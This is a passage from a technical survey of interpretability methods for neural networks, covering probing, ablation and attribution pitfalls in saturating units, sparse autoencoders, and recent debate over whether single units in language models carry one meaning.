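In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) tried both kinds of reading on networks whose task has a known solution. The networks had to evaluate expressions such as (10 − (5 + 3)), built from whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets.

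One type of network received the bracket structure in advance and used only two tanh units to combine two numbers and an operator at a time. The researchers could follow its method completely. The first unit saturated near 1 for addition and the second did so for subtraction, so the saturated unit marked the operation while the other carried the value of the expression. The two units are easy to read as a pair, but neither has a fixed meaning by itself, because each marks the operation in some cases and carries the value in others.

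The other main type of network was a GRU with 15 hidden units, which read the expressions one symbol at a time. Hupkes and colleagues found it hard to draw definite conclusions from plots of its units, even with so few of them. Two units changed sharply when the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, though one of these had hardly any direct influence on the output. A third seemed to respond to minus signs and to do other things as well, and a fourth might have tracked how much of the expression a minus sign applied to.

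They therefore wrote down two methods the GRU might be using and worked out what each would require it to store at each step. The recursive method calculates the contents of each bracket separately and stores the earlier results. The cumulative method keeps a single running total, along with a "mode" that determines whether to add or subtract the next number. After the network reads the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive method would hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket, while the cumulative method would hold 6, the value of 5 − 2 + 3.

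Using linear probes on the 15 activations, the researchers recovered quantities that they could not establish from single units. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive results. A probe for the mode was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine.

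Comparing probes for two specific methods tells us more than testing whether a single property is decodable, because both probes had the same activations and the same number of weights. The fit was still imperfect. Accuracy was low for expressions that nest their brackets towards the right, which the cumulative method should handle easily. The predicted total also changed smoothly at every symbol, whereas the true total jumps at each number and stays constant in between.

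The result for the mode is more surprising than the result for the running total, because nothing in the training required the mode to be linearly readable. The training came close to requiring this for the running total, since the GRU's own linear output layer learned to read the final answer from the same 15 units. A comparison with an untrained GRU would help show how much of this readability comes from learning, because even random recurrent weights preserve some information about recent symbols.

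Hupkes and colleagues also considered probing the gates. The network uses gate values only after multiplying them by other quantities, so a linear probe might miss what they encode. A more complex probe could find it, but might also find features that the network never uses. Even a linear probe cannot show whether the GRU relies on the mode it encodes. Testing that requires changing the part of the state that encodes the mode and checking whether the network's answer changes.

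## What ablation finds in saturating networks

Ablation tests directly whether a network uses a unit. Researchers remove the unit or fix its output and then measure how much worse the network performs. If E is the network's error, the unit's importance is

importance = E(without the unit) − E(with the unit)

The next layer still needs a value in place of the ablated unit's output, so the researcher has to choose one. For sigmoid units, this choice can determine the result.

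### Zero, mean and resample ablation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the usual ways to ablate a unit. Zero ablation sets the unit's output to 0 for every input. Mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

Suppose a sigmoid unit always outputs between 0.45 and 0.55, with an average of 0.5, and has an outgoing weight of 2 to every unit in the next layer. In the equivalent tanh network, the same unit outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 and has outgoing weights of 1. The table shows how much each kind of ablation changes the next layer's preactivations.

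| Replacement value | Sigmoid network | Equivalent tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.1 to −0.9 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Mean | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Another input | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The two networks produce identical outputs, and the unit carries very little information in either. Zero ablation still lowers every preactivation in the next layer of the sigmoid network by about 1, because setting a sigmoid output to 0 is the same as setting the corresponding tanh output to −1, the extreme end of its range. This shift alone could account for any loss of accuracy, and raising the next layer's biases by 1 would recover most of what was lost. Mean and resample ablation avoid this problem because they have the same effect in both networks.

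Zero is neutral for a tanh unit only if the unit's outputs centre on zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats all three methods as moving a component by a distance that depends on its value for that input. A tanh unit that usually outputs 0.9 moves a long way when a researcher sets it to 0.

A unit's mean activation can also be a value it almost never produces. In the image-denoising network described earlier, many trained tanh units are at −1 for half of the inputs and at 1 for the rest, so their mean is about 0. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation averages the activations, while resample ablation averages the effects of different replacements. Suppose a sigmoid unit outputs 0 or 1 equally often and feeds a second sigmoid unit through a weight of 8 and a bias of −4. The second unit normally outputs 0.018 or 0.982. Mean ablation holds it at 0.5 for every input, whereas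 resampling leaves it unchanged half the time and switches it to its other value the other half. The average absolute error is 0.48 for both methods, but the average squared error is twice as large with resampling.

Mean and resample ablation also leave some information in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these methods delete only what varies across the dataset. If every test sentence is in English, a unit that detects English will look unimportant.

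Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component can do harm. Deletion removes information the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts later layers into states that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with whichever constant gives the lowest error. They tested this on the language model GPT-2-small, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the error with the best constant was 11% of the error under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. Most of the harm that these methods measured was therefore spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of units, not sigmoid units, so a poor replacement value can also distort ablation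 in networks without saturating units.

The choice of ablation method matters even more when researchers replace many components at once. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling gave results within seven percentage points of each other when researchers removed a set of components from a language model. When they instead kept that set and replaced everything else, 33% of the model's predictions survived under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling.

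### How saturation downstream hides an effect

Even with a good replacement value, a unit's effect may disappear in the next layer. Suppose removing a unit lowers the preactivation of a sigmoid unit in the next layer by 1.

| Preactivation before | Preactivation after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.245 |

The removed unit makes the same contribution in both rows, but its measured effect is about 425 times larger in the second. A small effect may mean that the unit contributes little, or that other units have already pushed the next layer far onto the flat part of its activation curve.

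Ablation can be misleading when units are redundant. Suppose two units each output 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and both feed a third sigmoid unit that has a weight of 8 on each input and a bias of −4.

| Units left in place | Preactivation of the third unit | Output of the third unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 0.99999 |
| Either one | 4 | 0.982 |
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |

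Removing either unit alone lowers the output by 0.018, so someone testing units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers it by 0.982, about 27 times the sum of the two separate effects.

Ablating units one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. If the third unit had a bias of −12, it would be on only when the first two units were both on. Removing either would then lower the third unit's output by 0.964, and the separate effects would add up to nearly twice the effect of removing both. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, note that the result of an ablation depends on whether a feature is one of several sufficient causes or one of several necessary ones.

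They also found that flat regions are common in a network without sigmoid units. They took GoogLeNet, an image classifier with ReLU units, and gradually brightened images from black to their normal intensity. For most of the thirty images they plotted, the score of the winning class levelled off by the time the image reached about 20% of its normal intensity. The scores before the final softmax step, which turns them into probabilities, also levelled off, as did the activations in the intermediate layers. Although the output of a single ReLU unit has no upper limit, a combination of ReLU units can level off. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises until x = 1 and then stays flat.

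### Removing units in groups

Group ablation, which removes several units together, can reveal redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small handwritten-digit network in which removing two hidden units together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. With both removed, the network misclassified digits it had still recognised when either one was removed alone. The earlier lesions of unit clusters in multitask networks used the same approach on a larger scale.

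Redundancy can differ greatly between groups of units in the same model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six units involved in predicting "an" before a vowel. The researchers removed nearly all the other units in the same layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. Then removing any single member of the group left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. In another group, which helps copy text from earlier in the prompt, removing one member raised it from 0.05 to 7.37.

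Testing every group is impossible in all but tiny networks. A layer of 650 units has 210,925 pairs, and even 20 units form about a million different subsets. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) summarises a unit's role by averaging its effect over all subsets S of the other units:

φᵢ = (1/N) Σ_S [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

V is the network's performance with only the units in S in place, N is the number of units, and C counts the subsets of the same size as S. In the example of two redundant units, each raises the output by 0.964 if the other is absent and by 0.018 if the other is present. Each unit's average is 0.491, so the two averages add up to the joint effect of 0.982. In practice, researchers have to estimate the average from a sample of subsets.

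Ablating a unit can have a small effect even when no spare unit takes over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some apparent compensation is opposition that existed before the ablation. Suppose a unit adds 1 to a score, and a later unit responds to it by subtracting 0.4. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1. The later unit seems to have made up for 0.4 of the loss, but it has only stopped subtracting.

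### Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Ablating thousands of units separately is slow, whereas one backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to all of them. Multiplying a unit's gradient by its activation estimates the effect of setting it to zero. The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the unit's activation, but it fails on the flat part of a curve. In the two-unit example, the gradient for each unit is 8 × h(1 − h), or about 0.00005, where h is the output of the third unit. This is even further from the effect of ablating both units than the single ablations were.

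Sundararajan and colleagues found the same problem in GoogLeNet. The network classified one photograph as a reflex camera with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out these regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradients had highlighted the wrong part of the image.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, respond by adding up gradients along a path. They choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. The score for input i is its integrated gradient:

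(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The path crosses the steep part of the curve even if it ends on a flat part. For F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, but the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2, so the integrated gradient is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the full change in F. The scores for all inputs always add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

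DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, developed, replaces slopes with finite differences. It runs the network on a reference input and records every activation. For a sigmoid, tanh or ReLU unit, its basic rule then uses the ratio

Δh / Δz

where Δh and Δz are the differences in the unit's activation and preactivation between the actual and the reference input. DeepLIFT passes these ratios back through the network much as backpropagation passes slopes. Suppose the two redundant units output 0 for the reference input. The third unit's preactivation then rises by 16 and its output by 0.982, so the ratio is 0.061.

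| Method | Score for each of the two redundant units |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.00005 |
| Removing that unit alone | 0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.491 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.491 |

The last two methods agree here because the units have identical roles, but they can differ in larger networks. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT may give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because finite differences do not obey the chain rule. Integrated gradients depend only on the function, but that does not make their scores uniquely correct. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input. The average over subsets gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

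Both methods also need a reference point, which raises the same problem as choosing a replacement value. For a hidden sigmoid unit, a baseline of 0 is again an extreme. DeepLIFT's reference activations come from an actual run of the network, so they are at least consistent with one another, but the researcher still chooses the reference input. According to *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), integrated gradients can also suffer from saturation along the path.

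A related problem affects the attention heads of current language models, which use a softmax to distribute a fixed total of attention over earlier words. If two words carry nearly the same information and share nearly all the attention, lowering the score of one moves attention to the other, and the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient with respect to the attention score is then close to zero, even if each word matters to the output. Its proposed remedy includes flattening the softmax during the backward pass.

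### Skeletonization

Ablation of sigmoid networks began early. Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, wanted to remove unnecessary units so that the remaining network would learn better and be easier to describe by simple rules. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. To avoid testing each unit separately, they multiplied its output by an imaginary coefficient α, which is 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a removed one, and estimated the relevance as

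−∂E/∂α at α = 1

They then removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated the process. Activations in their networks ranged from −1 to 1, so setting α to 0 put a unit in the middle of its range, rather than at the bottom as it would with outputs between 0 and 1.

One of Mozer and Smolensky's networks had to switch on if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and the other learned the exception. The estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, so skeletonization would remove the exception unit and leave a network that follows a simple rule and is right in 15 of 16 cases. The rule unit ranked higher only because Mozer and Smolensky measured relevance with the absolute error. When they used the squared error, whose slope shrinks towards zero as the answers become correct, the exception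 unit came out as slightly more relevant.

They recognised that a unit with large outgoing weights may have little influence if the next layer is near saturation. Saturation also affects their gradient estimate, which would give each unit in the redundant pair a relevance close to zero. Removing one unit at a time reduces this problem, because removing the first of the pair lowers the third unit's preactivation from 12 to 4 and raises the gradient for the remaining unit from 0.00005 to 0.14.

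Skeletonization worked well on small problems. In one task, a network classified trains as eastbound or westbound from seven features, six of which were partly correlated with the answer. Skeletonization reduced the inputs to two that were sufficient for the task in all 100 runs, while removing inputs at random would have succeeded in 9.5% of runs. In another task, the network had to output one of four inputs, selected by two others. Networks trained with four hidden units failed in 17% of runs, but none of those trimmed from eight hidden units to four failed.

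Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the target even without retraining. They inferred that the network was not distributing the solution over all its hidden units. But a highly redundant code could also explain this result, as the example with 30 copies of each unit showed.

### Two number units in an LSTM

Removing units one at a time works well if no other unit can stand in for the one removed. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found two such units in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They tested whether it gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect form, such as "greets" over "greet" in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". They then set each unit's output to zero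 in turn and repeated the tests. An LSTM unit's output lies between −1 and 1, so zero is the middle of its range.

Only two of the 1,300 units consistently brought accuracy in the hardest sentences down to around chance, which is 50%.

| Sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
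| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boys near the car kindly greet the guy | 99.2% | 63.7% | little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Unit 776 mattered for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. On a collection of sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so someone using only that collection would have missed the singular unit.

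The LSTM also had a distributed code for number. In simple sentences, ablating any single unit did little harm. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the units except the two long-range ones, and it could decode the subject's number for several words after the subject. Around the second noun, the probe's output began to match that noun's number instead. The researchers identified ten more units with this short-range behaviour. Because removing any ten units may do some damage, they used 1,000 random groups of ten as a control. Removing the ten short-range units together reduced accuracy in the simple sentences significantly more than removing the random groups did.

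The LSTM's saturating gates appear to support the local code. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb. Its weights push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their values through the nouns in between. The key findings also held in networks trained from different starting weights.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a local code for sentiment in a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, which they trained to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit separated positive from negative reviews, although the training data contained no sentiment labels. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached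 92.88%, so they concluded that the model stored almost all its information about sentiment in the one unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this conclusion by training a new classifier on every unit except that one.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
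| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |

Accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. On the Stanford data, short excerpts from film reviews, classifiers trained on 100 random units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. Information about sentiment was therefore both concentrated in one unit and spread over many others. Radford and colleagues had shown that the single unit was sufficient for the task, but not that the rest of the layer lacked the same information.

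Training a new classifier after each removal makes this a test of what the remaining units encode. The language model itself kept all its units, so the test does not show whether the model needs the sentiment unit to write reviews. Radford and colleagues had experimented on the model itself by fixing the unit at 1 or −1 during text generation, and the resulting reviews were mostly positive or negative to match. This is good evidence that the unit influences the output. However, the experiment is deliberate spoofing in Li and Janson's terms, and a unit can have a strong effect when forced to an extreme even if the model does not need it in normal operation.

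*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* studied later language models and found that a single direction in activation space, rather than a single unit, captured most of the information about sentiment. Intervening along this direction changed the models' behaviour.

### Selectivity and importance

The number units and the sentiment unit attracted attention because each responds clearly to one property. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* whether such selective units are generally more important than others. They tested a small network for handwritten digits and two convolutional networks for photographs, all with ReLU in every layer except the output. In the convolutional networks, they counted each feature map, the output of one pattern detector applied across the image, as one unit.

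They measured selectivity with the relative mean, one of the four measures that Martin compared. They then set each unit to zero and took the increase in error as its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. The later layers showed no relationship.

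The relative mean overstates the selectivity of sparse ReLU units, which may explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Morcos and colleagues found much the same with mutual information, which also captures information a unit carries about several classes. Redundancy among selective units could also weaken the correlation.

The replacement value is less likely to have exaggerated the effects in these networks. Morcos and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation in their CIFAR-10 networks and found that zero ablation did significantly less damage, possibly because ReLU units often output zero anyway. The comparison could easily turn out differently for sigmoid units.

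The researchers also removed growing numbers of random units. Networks that had memorised randomly labelled images lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct labels. Dropout protected the memorising networks only while the share of units removed did not exceed the share switched off in training. This fits the idea that such networks make just enough copies to survive dropout. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalised best also tolerated the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst.

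Later studies qualified the result about selectivity. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* presented evidence that removing individual units can damage performance on single classes. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), another study confirmed the result for single units but found signs of a mild benefit from selectivity when it removed many units in succession.

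Ablating a trained network also cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To test this, *Selectivity considered harmful* added a term to the training objective that raised or lowered the selectivity of all units. Networks did not need class-selective units, and selectivity sometimes made them perform worse. A further study found that lowering selectivity made networks more robust to natural image corruptions but less robust to deliberate attacks.

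*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class-selective units are important for learning in the first epochs. Ablating units only after training would miss this role.

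## Recovering features, and sigmoid functions in current models

Probing and ablation start from a feature or unit the researcher has already chosen. When features lie along directions that span many units, researchers also need a way to find those directions without knowing in advance what they represent. They often use sparse autoencoders, but saturation can make the results misleading. Current language models still contain sigmoid and tanh functions, but mostly in places where the argument about dense activity does not apply.

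### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, leaving the original network unchanged. Its encoder turns the layer's activation vector h into a longer vector of feature activations f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild h:

ĥ = W_dec f + b

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, usually with its length fixed at 1. Training minimises

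‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total feature activity, so the SAE learns to describe each input with few features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind current language models.

In the rotated two-unit layer described earlier, feature A adds (0.71, 0.71) to the activations and feature B adds (−0.71, 0.71). An SAE could learn these two directions, or it could learn the unit axes, with a separate entry for each sign of each unit. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, so which one training favours depends on the penalty on total activity. If A and B are independent and each is present in half of all inputs, the average total activity is 1 for the feature directions and 1.06 for the unit axes.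 If each is present in a tenth of inputs, the averages are 0.20 and 0.27. The penalty therefore favours the feature directions by a much larger proportion when features are rare.

An SAE assumes that few features are present at once and that their effects on the activations add up. A densely active layer can satisfy both assumptions. Its units may all rest at 0.5, which the bias b accounts for, while a few features move them away from it. When units saturate, however, the effects no longer add up. The table shows the output of a sigmoid unit when features A and B each raise its preactivation by 3.

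| Resting preactivation | Neither feature | Either one | Both | Both, if the effects added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.405 |

The decoder can only add directions, so in the last row, those learned from A and B separately would predict an output of 1.405, which no sigmoid unit can produce. Training might correct the error by adding a third entry for A and B together, which an observer could mistake for a separate feature. If each feature raised the preactivation from 0 by only 0.2, the additive prediction would be off by 0.001. SAEs should therefore work better on a dense layer that stays on the steep part of the curve than on a nearly binary one.

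Training the SAE on preactivations would avoid the problem, because a preactivation is a weighted sum. But the SAE would then also have to reproduce differences that saturation removes before the next layer. ReLU layers can break additivity too, when two features together push a unit above zero but neither does so alone. SAE research has concentrated on transformers, whose residual stream is better suited to SAEs. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output.

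### Single units and learned directions in vision models

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find learned directions clearer than single units. They used ResNet50, an image classifier with ReLU units, and found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an SAE. The factorisation approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a limited set of directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or weights.

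In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Correct with single units | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Weakly activating photographs from similar classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
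| Photographs with synthetic images added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment prevented participants from answering correctly without noticing what the unit responded to. They could otherwise do this if, for example, all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, by choosing the image without one. Assuming that participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about 70% of trials with directions and 52% of trials with units. Many single units were therefore readable, although directions were readable more often, especially in deeper layers.

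Removing a learned direction also lowered the network's class scores more than removing a single unit did, except in the earliest layers. This is partly expected, since one direction can involve many units.

For the final version of the paper in 2026, Colin and colleagues repeated the comparison on VGG16, another ReLU classifier, and again found directions more interpretable than single units. The directions in ResNet50 were less aligned with single units than those in VGG16. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but the difference appeared only when participants judged directions. The same team ran the replication, and the task measures whether images visibly belong together. The researchers caution that participants can sort images correctly without understanding what drives a unit.

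### Softmax linear units

Another approach is to change the activation function so that training produces readable units in the first place. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, multiplied each preactivation in a layer by its softmax weight:

hᵢ = zᵢ · e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The weights add up to 1, so increasing one unit's weight leaves less for the others. For example, the preactivation patterns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, and ReLU leaves both unchanged. The softmax linear unit turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The concentrated pattern loses 5% of its length and the spread-out one loses 75%.

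In blinded tests, the share of units for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with little loss of performance. The gain was smaller in the largest models. To preserve performance, the researchers had to add a normalisation step after the activation function. This step can scale small outputs back up, so features spread thinly over many units may still reach the next layer. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the new function might make some features easier to read while making others even harder to read.

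### SiLU and SwiGLU

Transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain units like those in earlier sections. Many open language models have a sigmoid inside their MLP layers. It forms part of the sigmoid linear unit:

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

In a SwiGLU layer, which Qiu, Wang and colleagues describe in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) as standard in many open models, each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and outputs

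h = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU has no upper bound. It outputs 0 when z is 0 and only −0.03 when z is −5, so it lacks the resting level of 0.5 that makes sigmoid layers dense. Whether a SiLU layer becomes sparse still depends on the preactivations it learns. If they are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 84% of the outputs are more than 0.1 away from zero, the same share as in the earlier tanh example.

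A SwiGLU unit can also carry two messages because u can be negative. If g is 3, the unit outputs 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the output shrinks to about 0.3 in size. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat the positive and negative outputs of a unit as two separate features. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to 1, and

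h ≈ g · u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

Strong positive outputs thus require a large g + u, and strong negative outputs require a large g − u. These two quantities correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the layer's input. As with off units, the inputs with the highest outputs show only one direction, the one for g + u.

### Sigmoid gates on attention outputs

A plain sigmoid appears in the gates that Qiu and colleagues added to attention. An attention head gathers information from the current and earlier tokens (words or parts of words), and the gate multiplies the head's output Y:

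Y′ = Y · σ(XW)

Here X represents the current token, W contains learned weights, and each channel, or entry, of Y is multiplied separately. The researchers trained several versions in 15-billion-parameter language models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
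| One for each channel of each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Channel gates shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same value for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| One for each channel, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The density argument fails for these gates because a gate adds nothing to the next layer by itself, and a gate near zero suppresses its channel. Qiu and colleagues found most gate values concentrated near zero, so the mean of 0.116 does not reflect gates that all sit at about that value.

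The last row of the table tests whether the g0ates need to be able to close. The researchers replaced the sigmoid with 0.5 + 0.5σ, which stays above 0.5, so the gates could not close. The model kept only about half of the improvement in perplexity and still directed almost as much attention to the first token as the model without gates. A head's total attention is fixed, so a head with nothing useful to contribute often places it on the first token. A gate that can close gives the head another way to suppress its output.

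*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a second measurement, in which mean gate values are around 0.11 and first-token attention falls from 47% to 4%. Sparse gates do not necessarily make channels readable, because a closed gate shows that a channel contributes little on one input but doesn't show what the channel represents.

### tanh and erf in place of normalisation

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which keep activations on a stable scale. RMSNorm, a common type, divides every value in a vector by the root mean square of the whole vector. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces these layers with Dynamic Tanh:

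DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where training sets α, γ and β. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a search for better functions, which led to

Derf(x) = erf(αx + s)

In that study, Derf outperformed Dynamic Tanh and the usual normalisation layers in tasks involving images, speech and DNA sequences.

For the vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 10), with α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, doubling the last value to 20 hardly changes the last output under either RMSNorm or Dynamic Tanh. The other three outputs shrink from 0.10 to 0.05 in size under RMSNorm but stay at 0.24 under Dynamic Tanh. Both methods compress the outlier, but Dynamic Tanh does so without affecting the other values. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by decoupling.

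Replacing normalisation with tanh doesn't make values much denser, because normalised values are already dense. In a Gaussian vector with a standard deviation of 1, 92% of values are more than 0.1 away from zero. The MLP units also keep their own activation functions, such as ReLU.

For single units, it matters more that tanh and erf act on each value separately. Apart from the effect of its learned scale for each channel, rotating RMSNorm's input rotates its output in the same way. Dynamic Tanh removes this symmetry. Bird's experiments with autoencoders suggest that training could then favour the unit axes, although he did not test transformers.

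*SCALAR* (2025), a study of SAEs in small language models, replaces normalisation with Dynamic Tanh. This is one of the closest links between SAEs and saturating functions, but the researchers chose the function because it makes the slopes of an MLP block easier to calculate. The study does not test whether saturation makes features harder to recover.

### Single units in current language models

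*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard view that superposition makes it very rare for a single unit in a language model to correspond to one concept. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenged this view in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

One of Cammarata's examples is a unit in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken it as evidence that units mix features arbitrarily. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Cammarata now thinks the unit detects pointed, V-shaped contours, since it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces.

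In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The network hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he counted each unit's positive and negative outputs separately, as "neuron poles", and got a figure of about 90%.

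Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that understanding part of what a unit does guarantees a complete understanding. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the work important but points out that the figures of 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable.

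Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support parts of both positions. They compared single units with the features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In an automated test based on the strongest activations, single units were about as interpretable as transcoder features. When the test used examples from the full range of activations, single units' scores fell noticeably more than those of transcoder features. A unit can therefore have a clear meaning when it is most active and several meanings at lower activations.

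Many transcoder features were also close copies of single units. In the late layers of Gemma models, such copies made up 6% to 37% of the features, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were copies of units. This is evidence that the units are a natural basis for at least part of the computation.

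Other features had no single-unit equivalent. The researchers looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases among transcoder features and single units, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each candidate contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features, but for almost none with single units.

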